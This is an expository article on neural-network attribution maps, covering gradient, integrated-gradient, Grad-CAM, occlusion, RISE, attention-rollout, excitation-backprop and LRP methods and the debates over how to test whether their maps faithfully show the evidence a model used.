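# Do attention maps and learned explanations show the evidence a model actually uses?

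## What would it mean for a map to show the evidence a model used?

An attribution map is a set of scores, one for each part of an input, meant to express how much that part mattered to one output of a machine-learning model. The parts are pixels or small patches in an image, and words or pieces of words in a text. Software usually draws the scores for an image as a coloured overlay. Neural networks, the models behind most image and language software, contain millions of learned numbers that nobody can read as reasons, and researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing attribution maps as a partial remedy. Developers use the maps to look for faults in a network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also imagined a doctor who receives a network's diagnosis together with the part of the scan that led to it. Both uses depend on the map being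 right about the network, which is hard to check because there is no record of the evidence the network used to compare the map with.

To a computer, a photograph of a sailing boat on a lake is a long list of numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, which give the brightness of each pixel. An image classifier is a function that turns this list into one score for each class, such as "boat", "horse" or "train". Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called weights, until the right class usually gets the highest score. A last step called the softmax often converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If $f(x)$ is the score for "boat", an attribution map is a second list, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, in which $\phi_i$ stands for the contribution of pixel $i$ to $f(x)$.

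Much the same is true of text. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a network to read the beginning of a sentence and predict whether the coming verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular because the subject is "key", not "cabinets". The network represents each word as a vector of 128 numbers, called its embedding, and an attribution map gives each of the five words one score. If "key" gets the highest score, the map matches English grammar, but it may or may not match what the network computed.

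### The simple maps and their formulas

The cheapest map is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input number moves slightly and the others stay still:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Many implementations take its absolute value. For a word, which is a whole vector, the usual score is the length of the gradient vector. One forward and one backward pass through the network yield the scores for every pixel at once. A variant multiplies the gradient by the input itself:

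$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The product of gradient and input makes sense for a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, because there it equals $w_i x_i$, exactly the amount that feature $i$ adds to the total. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) explain that the plain gradient measures sensitivity, or how much a change in the input would change the output, while the product estimates how much the actual input contributed.

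Deep networks are not linear, and both formulas fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable case in which $f$ climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, often a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

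$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable case, the formula returns 1, the full rise. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Evaluating the gradient 20 to 300 times usually approximates the integral well enough. However, the scores depend on the choice of baseline. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever a pixel equals its baseline value, so with a black baseline, the black hull of a boat gets a score of zero, however much the network depends on it.

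Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the computation from the pixels to a late layer of a convolutional network, a kind of image network whose layers slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations, a feature map $A^k$, with high values where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each of these grids to obtain one weight per filter, and then adds up the weighted grids:

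$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which leaves only the places that count in favour of the class. On a picture containing a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" each cover the correct animal, whereas some of the finer gradient-based maps of the time were almost the same for both. The maps are coarse because the last grid in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used has 14 × 14 cells, which software then stretches to the size of the photograph.

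Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. It covers one part $p$ of the input with a neutral value, runs the network again and records the loss:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

This takes $n + 1$ runs for a sentence of $n$ words. Abnar and Zuidema's version, which they call blank-out, replaces each word in turn with a token that means "unknown".

RISE, a method by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covers many parts at a time and at random. With $M$ for a random mask that keeps some pixels and blackens the rest, and $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the score of pixel $i$ is

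$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M)\,\big|\, M_i = 1\big]$$

This is the average output over all the masks that keep pixel $i$. In practice the method draws $N$ masks, weights each mask by the output it produced, adds them up and divides by how often a pixel is kept. Petsiuk and colleagues draw the masks on a small grid, enlarge them smoothly and shift them by a random amount. Masking each pixel independently would create speckle that can disturb the network, and there would be far too many possible masks to sample.

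Attention weights differ from all of these in that the network computes them for its own purposes. They belong to the Transformer, the architecture introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which now underlies most language models and many image models. At each layer every position in the input, say each word, has three vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Position $i$ compares its query with every key and then takes a weighted average of the values:

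$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax makes the weights $a_{ij}$ sum to one over $j$. People often read $a_{ij}$ as the importance of word $j$, but it describes only one step in the middle of a long computation. By the higher layers, as Bastings and Filippova point out, the vector at the position of "cabinets" may already carry information from "key" and from every other word.

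Attention rollout, one of two methods that Abnar and Zuidema proposed, tries to follow this mixing back to the words. In a Transformer each layer adds its result to what was there before, so part of every position's content skips the attention step altogether. Rollout allows for this by giving half the weight to the attention matrix $W$ and half to the identity matrix $I$, and then multiplies the layers together:

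$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}^{(L)} \hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

A matrix product of this kind is a sum over routes. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) works through an example with three positions and two layers. The first position's input can reach its own second-layer vector by staying in place, by passing through position two, or by passing through position three. Rollout multiplies the two weights along each route and adds the three products. If there are only two words and each attends equally to both, the raw weights are 0.5 and 0.5 in every layer, but two layers of rollout give 0.625 to a word's own input and 0.375 to the other word's. The formula uses only attention weights, so it leaves out what the value vectors contain and what later parts of the network do with them.

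Excitation backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), two other families of methods, pass a quantity from the output back to the input, layer by layer, using fixed rules to divide it up.

### Evidence used

All these scores should measure the evidence a model used for a particular output, meaning the parts of the input on which that output causally depends. We can test whether a part belongs to the evidence by changing it and running the same model again. It does if the change alters the output, either with the rest of the input intact or with some of the rest also removed. This definition doesn't depend on whether a person would consider the part relevant.

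The causal question here is how the input affects the model's output. Pixels that depict water may well raise a classifier's score for "boat", even though water does not make something a boat, and editing the photograph can show whether they do. A map does not necessarily show such effects. Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference. These associations are causal only under assumptions that users of the methods rarely state. Even an intervention requires choosing what to put in place of the removed part. Painting a lake black and replacing it with a meadow are different changes, and a classifier may respond differently to each.

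The boat on the water is a real case from *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of labelled photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the local texture of a whole image in a single long vector. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above those that do not, was fairly close on boats, at 77.20% for the deep network and 70.88% for the Fisher vectors. For sheep the gap was about 25 percentage points. Despite the similar scores on boats, the LRP maps suggested that the classifiers had not both learned what a boat looks like. Most of the relevance fell on the boat for the deep network and on the water below it for the Fisher vectors. Maps averaged over many boat pictures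 had the same pattern, with the Fisher vectors' relevance concentrated towards the bottom of the frame, where the water usually is.

That conclusion depends on LRP being right about the Fisher vector classifier. Bach and colleagues checked this by disturbing image regions in the order of their LRP scores, and the classifier's output fell faster than when they disturbed regions in random order. This is good evidence that the maps carry information about the classifier, though random order is a weak baseline. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the same sort of classifier recognising trains by the rails and horses by a copyright watermark that many of the horse pictures carried. Such a classifier does well on test photographs from the same source but fails on a boat on a trailer.

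### Faithful and plausible maps

If the Fisher vector classifier relies on the water to identify a boat, an accurate map of its evidence would highlight the lake. A map that highlights the hull and sails would be wrong, even though most people would prefer it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. For an attribution map, plausibility is how well the map matches what a person would point to, and faithfulness is how well it matches the evidence the model used. This sense of faithfulness is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's, since a map can pick out the right pixels without showing how the model combined them. For the Fisher vectors, the map of the lake is faithful but implausible, while the map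 of the boat is plausible but unfaithful. For the deep network, a map of the boat is probably both plausible and faithful. Because the two qualities can coincide, people easily mistake a plausible map for a faithful one.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be used to test its faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. They also object to human-made "gold" answers, because these record what the model ought to have relied on, and an explanation method should work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

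Explanations can also improve people's decisions without showing the evidence a model used. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model made its predictions. In their view, the worst case is a convincing but unfaithful explanation in a setting such as a court, where a judge takes it for the actual basis of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

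They also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so there will always be some input on which the two disagree. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that an explanation can be faithful enough for a given task or a given region of inputs. This seems right for attribution maps, where the useful question is usually how often a map is wrong and by how much.

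Reading a heat map as a list of contributions assumes that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption without endorsing it, and even a function of two inputs can violate it.

### Necessary and sufficient evidence

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, drew a tiny network that computes

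$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

for inputs that are not negative. Take $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, and let 0 stand for "removed". The output is 1. Set $x_1$ to 0 and it is still 1; set only $x_2$ to 0 and it is still 1. Set both to 0 and it drops to 0. A photograph with two boats behaves this way if one boat is enough for a full score: cover either and nothing happens, cover both and the class disappears.

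Which input did the network use? Two definitions help. Evidence is necessary if removing it changes the output while the rest stays in place. Evidence is sufficient if it preserves the output when everything else is gone. Here neither input is necessary by itself, either one is sufficient by itself, and the pair together is both. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, call these two notions "the building blocks of all successful explanations", and current work on images turns them into scores. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, cut an image into a set of regions $U$. For any group of regions $S$ they define

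$$\mathrm{Suff}(S) = f(x_S), \qquad \mathrm{Necc}(S) = 1 - f(x_{U \setminus S})$$

where $x_S$ is the image with only $S$ visible, $x_{U \setminus S}$ is the image with only $S$ hidden, and $f$ runs from 0 to 1. In the two-input example, $x_1$ alone has sufficiency 1 and necessity 0.

Sufficient and necessary evidence can occupy different areas of the same picture. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) places the work of Dabkowski and Gal in this tradition. They called the two areas the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region. If a picture contains two boats, the smallest sufficient region is one boat and the smallest destroying region is both. For tabular data, *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) gives a search-based version. In that version, a feature value is necessary to the extent that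 changing it alone can flip the model's decision, and sufficient to the extent that holding it fixed prevents changes to other features from flipping the decision.

An attribution map has only one number per input, so it must compress both facts into that number. The gradient of Shrikumar's function at (1, 1) is zero for both inputs because their sum is past where the output levels off. Occlusion also gives zero to both because it removes one input at a time. Someone who read either map literally would conclude that the network used neither input.

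The Shapley value avoids that result. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way of dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players, and in attribution the features are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the others take their baseline values. Add the features one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change in output at the moment it arrives. The Shapley value of a feature is its average credit over all possible orders:

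$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The example has two orders. In each, the input that comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each input receives one half. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that divides the whole output among the players, gives interchangeable players equal shares, gives nothing to a player who never makes a difference, and adds each player's shares when games are added together. The exact sum needs $2^d$ evaluations, which is generally too many beyond about 20 features, so practical methods estimate it from samples.

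One half each is a fair division, but it doesn't show whether each input is necessary or sufficient. Sarpong and Commey work through a different function, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the same point (1, 1). Setting either input to 0 makes the output 0, so each input is necessary and neither is sufficient alone, the opposite of the first function. The Shapley values are still one half each. The table below applies the formulas above to both functions, with a baseline of 0 and, for RISE, masks that keep each input half of the time.

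| Score of $x_1$ at (1, 1) | $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | $x_1 x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary by itself? | no | yes |
| Sufficient by itself? | yes | no |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| RISE | 1 | 1/2 |

In these two cases the gradient and occlusion follow necessity. RISE leans towards sufficiency, because it scores an input by the model's average output when that input is kept and others may be masked. Its scores need to be compared with the average output over all masks, which is what an input with no effect receives. In the first function, a third input with no effect would still score 3/4. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value fall between necessity and sufficiency and give both functions the same scores. All of these numbers are correct, but they can also change with the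 choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey show that if the baseline for $x_1 x_2$ is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_2$, since $x_2$ is the only input that differs from the baseline.

### Three yardsticks

Researchers judge attribution maps with three kinds of test. Location tests compare the map with a place where the evidence should be, such as a box a person drew around a boat or a mark the experimenter planted. Perturbation tests remove or restore the parts the map ranks highest and record the model's output, as the deletion score does. Agreement tests compare the map with another method's map of the same output from the same network.

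Location tests assume that the model uses the evidence in the marked place. For boxes drawn by people, this is often only a guess. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that if a classifier recognises a car partly by the road, a map that correctly includes the road scores lower for it. Bach and colleagues instead took the LRP maps as given and measured how much relevance fell outside the box, to find out how far each classifier relied on context. The same measurement can therefore count against the map or against the classifier, depending on which one the researcher already trusts. The assumption is safer for planted evidence, provided that the experimenter first confirms that the trained model depends on it.

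Perturbation tests rest on the assumption that a model's response to a damaged input reveals something about how it handles the intact one. Sundararajan and colleagues doubted this, since a score may drop simply because the training data contained no such images. Damage can also create new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may lead a classifier to report a balloon. A test that removes only one part at a time will also miss redundant evidence, such as the second boat.

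Agreement tests are valid only if the methods measure the same thing and at least one of them measures it well. Abnar and Zuidema used such a test to support rollout. Across 2,000 test sentences, the rank correlation with blank-out scores averaged 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout, both taken from the network's final layer. This large improvement supports rollout to the extent that blank-out identifies the words the network used. However, blank-out is a form of occlusion and gives a score of zero to any word whose information another word also provides.

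## How do excitation backprop and relevance propagation work, and do they trace the decision?

Occlusion and blank-out need only a network's inputs and outputs. Excitation backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also use the layers in between. Both assign a fixed amount of relevance to the output being explained and pass it back one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels or words, or a layer close to them.

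The amount moves from unit to unit. A unit, the basic building block of a neural network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and, in most image networks, replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose a unit has three inputs whose values, called activations, are 1, 4 and 1, and whose weights are 3, 1 and −2. Its output is 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 4. The third input suppresses the unit, so setting it to zero raises the output by 2. All three therefore belong to the evidence used. The gradient is the list of weights, (3, 1, −2). It is largest for the first input, to which the unit is most sensitive, although the second input adds more to the total.

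### Excitation backprop

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, wanted to locate objects in photographs with classifiers that had learned only from labels for whole images. They adapted a model of human visual attention in which units compete and one winner in each layer takes all. In their version chance decides the winner. Imagine a walker who starts at an output unit, such as "elephant", steps down to one of the units that feed it, then to one of the units that feed that one, and so on. From unit $i$, the probability of stepping to unit $j$ is

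$$P(j \mid i) = Z_i\, a_j \max(0, w_{ji}), \qquad Z_i = \frac{1}{\sum_k a_k \max(0, w_{ki})}$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $i$, and $Z_i$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Negative weights count as zero, so the walker never follows a suppressing connection. In the example, the positive contributions are 3 and 4, so $Z_i = 1/7$ and the walker goes to the three inputs with probabilities 3/7, 4/7 and 0. The suppressing input gets the same score as an input with no connection to the unit.

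A unit usually feeds many units in the layer above, called its parents here. The walker may arrive from any of them, so the unit's total probability is a sum:

$$P(j) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{parents of } j} P(j \mid i)\, P(i)$$

Applying this formula layer by layer gives every unit a probability. Zhang and colleagues stopped at an intermediate layer and added the probabilities of all units at each location to produce a map whose scores sum to one. They assumed that activations are never negative, which was true of most image networks at the time, and that a stronger activation means greater confidence that some visual feature is present.

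Zhang and colleagues also hoped the maps would show what a classifier had learned. For a photograph of a family, the map for "father" concentrated on the child, and they inferred that the classifier may rely on the presence of a child to identify a father. That inference is reasonable only if the map depends on the part of the network that separates "father" from "man".

In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the plain method did badly on exactly this point: its map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. Zhang and colleagues therefore invented a contrastive version. For each output unit they constructed a dual, a "non-elephant" unit whose weights are those of the elephant unit with the signs reversed, and subtracted its map from the elephant map. If $P_0$ is the starting signal, $P_1$ the matrix of step probabilities from the output to the layer below, $\bar P_1$ the same matrix for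 the dual units, and $P_2, P_3, \dots$ the matrices of the lower layers, the result is

$$C - \bar C = P_0\,(P_1 - \bar P_1)\,P_2 P_3 \cdots P_{n-1}$$

The two maps differ only in the first step, so one backward pass can compute their difference. If the example unit is an output unit, its dual has weights −3, −1 and 2, and the walker from the dual always goes to the third input. The contrastive signal is then (3/7, 4/7, −1), which includes the suppressing input again. Its negative signal travels down and cancels positive signals where both reach the same lower units. The final map still shows no evidence against the class, because the method replaces negative scores with zero at the end. It also still ignores suppressing connections below the top layer.

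### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP distributes the output score itself. Its basic rule gives each input a share in proportion to its contribution, with its sign:

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{a_j w_{ji}}{\sum_k a_k w_{ki}}\, R_i$$

$R_i$ is the relevance that unit $i$ has received from above. Most implementations add a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. For the example unit with relevance 5, the shares are 3/5, 4/5 and −2/5, and the scores are (3, 4, −2). The scores add up to the unit's relevance of 5, a property the LRP literature calls conservation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) states conservation as a requirement on the whole network, with the contributions in each layer summing to the output score.

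The scores (3, 4, −2) are also the gradient multiplied by the activations. This is no accident of the example. In networks made only of linear layers, ReLU units and max-pooling, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, recall from earlier work, the basic rule gives the same map as gradient times input. It therefore tends to produce the same speckled maps, and many users prefer a variant that treats positive and negative contributions separately:

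$$R_j = \sum_i \left( \alpha\, \frac{(a_j w_{ji})^+}{\sum_k (a_k w_{ki})^+} - \beta\, \frac{(a_j w_{ji})^-}{\sum_k (a_k w_{ki})^-} \right) R_i, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The superscripts select the size of the positive or the negative part. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only the positive contributions remain, and the example gives (15/7, 20/7, 0), five times the result of excitation backprop. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), a mathematical treatment of backward methods, describes this version of LRP and excitation backprop as the same rule. In practice, LRP starts from the class score, while excitation backprop starts from a probability of one. LRP also usually continues down to the pixels, using a special rule for the first layer, whereas excitation backprop stops earlier because pixel values may be negative.

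| Score for the example unit | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Basic LRP | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| LRP with α = 2, β = 1 | 30/7 | 40/7 | −5 |
| LRP with α = 1, β = 0 | 15/7 | 20/7 | 0 |
| Excitation backprop | 3/7 | 4/7 | 0 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop, before zeroing | 3/7 | 4/7 | −1 |

For this one unit, basic LRP gives exactly the same result as occlusion. This does not hold for whole networks, because many units in sequence are no longer linear.

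### Do the maps depend on the layers that decide?

A classifier's last layers turn a description of the image into a choice between "elephant" and "zebra". If the map stays the same when those layers change, it cannot explain the choice. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the first layer, and compared the map with the original after each step. They also randomised single layers while the others kept their trained weights. Finally, they trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

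When the network's layers were randomized, maps from the gradient and from Grad-CAM changed a great deal. Guided backprop, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, gave nearly the same picture throughout. Adebayo and colleagues compared it to an edge detector, which draws attractive outlines of objects without using a trained model. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high if the comparison ignored signs. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Multiplying by the input makes the shape of the image appear in the map whatever the weights are.

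Sixt and colleagues tested excitation backprop and the positive-weights rule, which Adebayo and colleagues had not reported on. They used 200 test images and three networks, including the widely used VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The maps from excitation backprop and from LRP with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ hardly changed even when some of the convolutional layers were random. They also found that a bug in the earlier guided backprop code had kept its maps identical even when early layers were random, though the maps really were insensitive to changes in later layers.

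A simpler experiment changed only the class being explained, not the network. On a picture of a cat and a dog, LRP with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". Over the whole test set, the maps for the true class and a randomly chosen class had a structural similarity index (SSIM) very close to 1, the value for identical images. Methods without this problem scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

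### Why the classes run together

Sixt and colleagues explain the failure by a property of matrices. Under the positive-weights rule, each layer multiplies the backward signal by a matrix with no negative entries. They prove that the product of a long sequence of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, provided that the matrices settle towards a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. A matrix of rank one has the form $C = c\,\gamma^{\mathsf T}$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are vectors, so for any starting signal $v$

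$$C v = c\,(\gamma^{\mathsf T} v)$$

The expression in brackets is a single number, so every class produces the same pattern $c$ and only its strength differs. Rescaling the map for display removes that difference too. Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix are arrows that all point into the positive quadrant. Each further multiplication replaces them with mixtures that lie between the old arrows, so the cone they span narrows towards a single direction.

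Two units per layer are enough to watch this happen. Let every layer use

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

and let "cat" start with the signal (1, 0) and "dog" with (0, 1). After one layer the cat signal is (0.6, 0.4), after two (0.52, 0.48) and after three (0.504, 0.496). The dog signal arrives as (0.496, 0.504). The starting points were as far apart as possible, yet a person could not tell the two maps apart.

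The difference between the signals shrinks fivefold per layer but keeps its direction, going from (1, −1) to (0.2, −0.2), (0.04, −0.04) and (0.008, −0.008). Rescaling the map makes it fully visible again. Contrastive excitation backprop sends down this kind of difference. Its step probabilities sum to one, so the "elephant" and "non-elephant" signals have the same total, and the pattern they share cancels exactly. This also fits a result from Zhang and colleagues. When they left out the factor $Z_i$, which guarantees equal totals, the map's highest point fell on the named object in 41.6% of difficult images, down from 72.3%.

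The contrastive version only partly fixes the problem. With more than two units, many differences are possible and they shrink at different rates, so in a deep network the slowest to shrink will dominate. The contrasts for many classes could then share one pattern or its negative. Sixt and colleagues accept that the contrastive version responds more to the class, but point out that only its top layer has negative entries and that adding fully connected layers would make it insensitive again.

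How much of this happens in a real network depends on its layers. Small convolutional filters mix only neighbouring locations, so signals converge locally first, and the map can retain coarse location information after losing finer detail. Sixt and colleagues took pairs of random signals at a late layer and measured their cosine similarity as they were propagated back towards the input, where 1 means the same direction. All the methods with modified rules reached at least 0.99 except basic LRP and Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT, although LRP with $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$ converged less strongly on VGG-16. In DeepLIFT, positive and negative relevance affect each other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that negative values keep the classes distinct.

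Many LRP users apply the basic rule to the final dense layers and an $\alpha\beta$ rule to the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, this combination made the maps respond to random weights, but mainly by brightening or dimming whole areas while the detail inside them stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the signals still converged.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a different account, which also covers guided backprop. A ReLU unit is active only if its weights point roughly the same way as the input. Discarding negative terms on the backward pass leaves a sum of such weight vectors. Their components perpendicular to the input tend to cancel, so the sum points along the input. Zheng, Sang and Xu prove that in a network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough filters, the map is approximately the image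 itself. They conclude that these maps represent the input information that takes part in the decision and should not be read as scores. The two accounts are compatible, and under either one, a sharp outline of an object is weak evidence that the object's class determined the map.

### What a randomisation test can show

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task could determine the result of a randomisation test. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains one digit on an empty background. A trained network should rely on the digit, and one with random weights can hardly respond to anything else, so even a perfect saliency method might return similar maps for both.

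Yona and Greenfeld built tasks without this problem. In one, the network had to detect whether the lower half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backprop highlighted only the espresso for a network that had learned the task, but both objects for a random network and for one not trained on the task. The plain gradient did the same. They concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backprop, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

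This refutes the claim that guided backprop is independent of the model. But it does not answer Sixt and colleagues' argument, because training on the new task can change the early layers too. If the early layers learn to respond weakly to baboons, a map that does not depend on the last layer will still leave out the baboon.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, compared two tests that gave conflicting results. Guided backprop and several LRP variants do badly under randomisation. But when they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image one after another, the class score fell faster with these methods' maps than with maps from the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. They gave two reasons why randomisation might rank the methods wrongly.

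One is that a method that returned fresh random noise for every network would get an almost perfect score. SSIM contains a term for how far two maps vary together, which is zero on average for unrelated random maps. Gradient maps of deep networks statistically resemble noise, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may come from this resemblance.

The other is that random weights preserve much of the network's behaviour. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, and a correct map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the old ones, so an accurate map should also stay similar. Large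 activations also tend to keep their influence under random weights. By their theorem, if the activations in one group are ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, the group with the smaller activations has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution to a unit.

Binder and colleagues would use the randomisation test only to check whether random weights affect the map at all, and not to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, and it makes tables of similarity scores much less convincing. Their argument is a weaker defence of the positive-weights rule, because the cat and dog experiment used an intact network and still produced almost the same map for two different outputs. A method can have this problem and still do well in the blurring test. Most ImageNet pictures show one main object, so blurring the most active part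 of the picture will lower the score of the right class even if the map would have been the same for any other class.

The result of this test also depends on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 to test SplitLRP, a variant of LRP that writes the network as a difference of two convex functions. The rank correlation between the old and new maps was about 1.00, which suggests the maps barely changed, but SSIM was between 0.45 and 0.56, which suggests they changed considerably. *Playing the Network Backward* compares routes through the network instead of maps. It treats the backward pass as a game in which players choose routes, and measures the distance between the distributions of routes. This distance separated trained from randomised networks even where their maps looked alike, so the backward calculation can contain information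 about the later layers that the map loses when it adds up all the routes arriving at a pixel.

### Relevance in transformers

Transformers break several assumptions behind these rules. Their activations can be negative, their attention weights depend on the input, and an attention step multiplies two computed quantities instead of multiplying an input by a fixed weight. Skip connections can also make relevance scores quickly become far too large. If a skip connection adds 101 and −100 to get 1, the basic LRP rule splits a relevance of 1 into scores of 101 and −100, which still sum to 1.

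Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, rescaled the relevance at such points and combined it with attention rollout. Rollout's map is the same for every class, because it uses only the attention weights $A$. Chefer and colleagues replaced rollout's matrix for each block with

$$\bar A = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot R)^+\big]$$

where $\nabla A$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, $R$ is their relevance under a positive-contributions rule, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the block's attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. The superscript again discards negative values. The product of these matrices over all the blocks has one row for the classification token, an extra position from which the network reads its answer, and that row is the map.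 A later version by the same group, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, describe, drops the relevance and multiplies the gradient by the attention weights themselves.

Since $\bar A$ depends on the class in every block, the map can differ between "cat" and "dog", whereas rollout gives the same map for both. The map omits evidence against the class, as excitation backprop does. The formula also multiplies matrices without negative entries, which blurs the map. With two words that attend equally to each other, two layers of rollout gave 0.625 and 0.375, and twelve layers give 0.5001 and 0.4999. In the method of Chefer and colleagues, the identity matrix counts for more when the other term is small, which slows the blurring, and each block uses the class gradient again.

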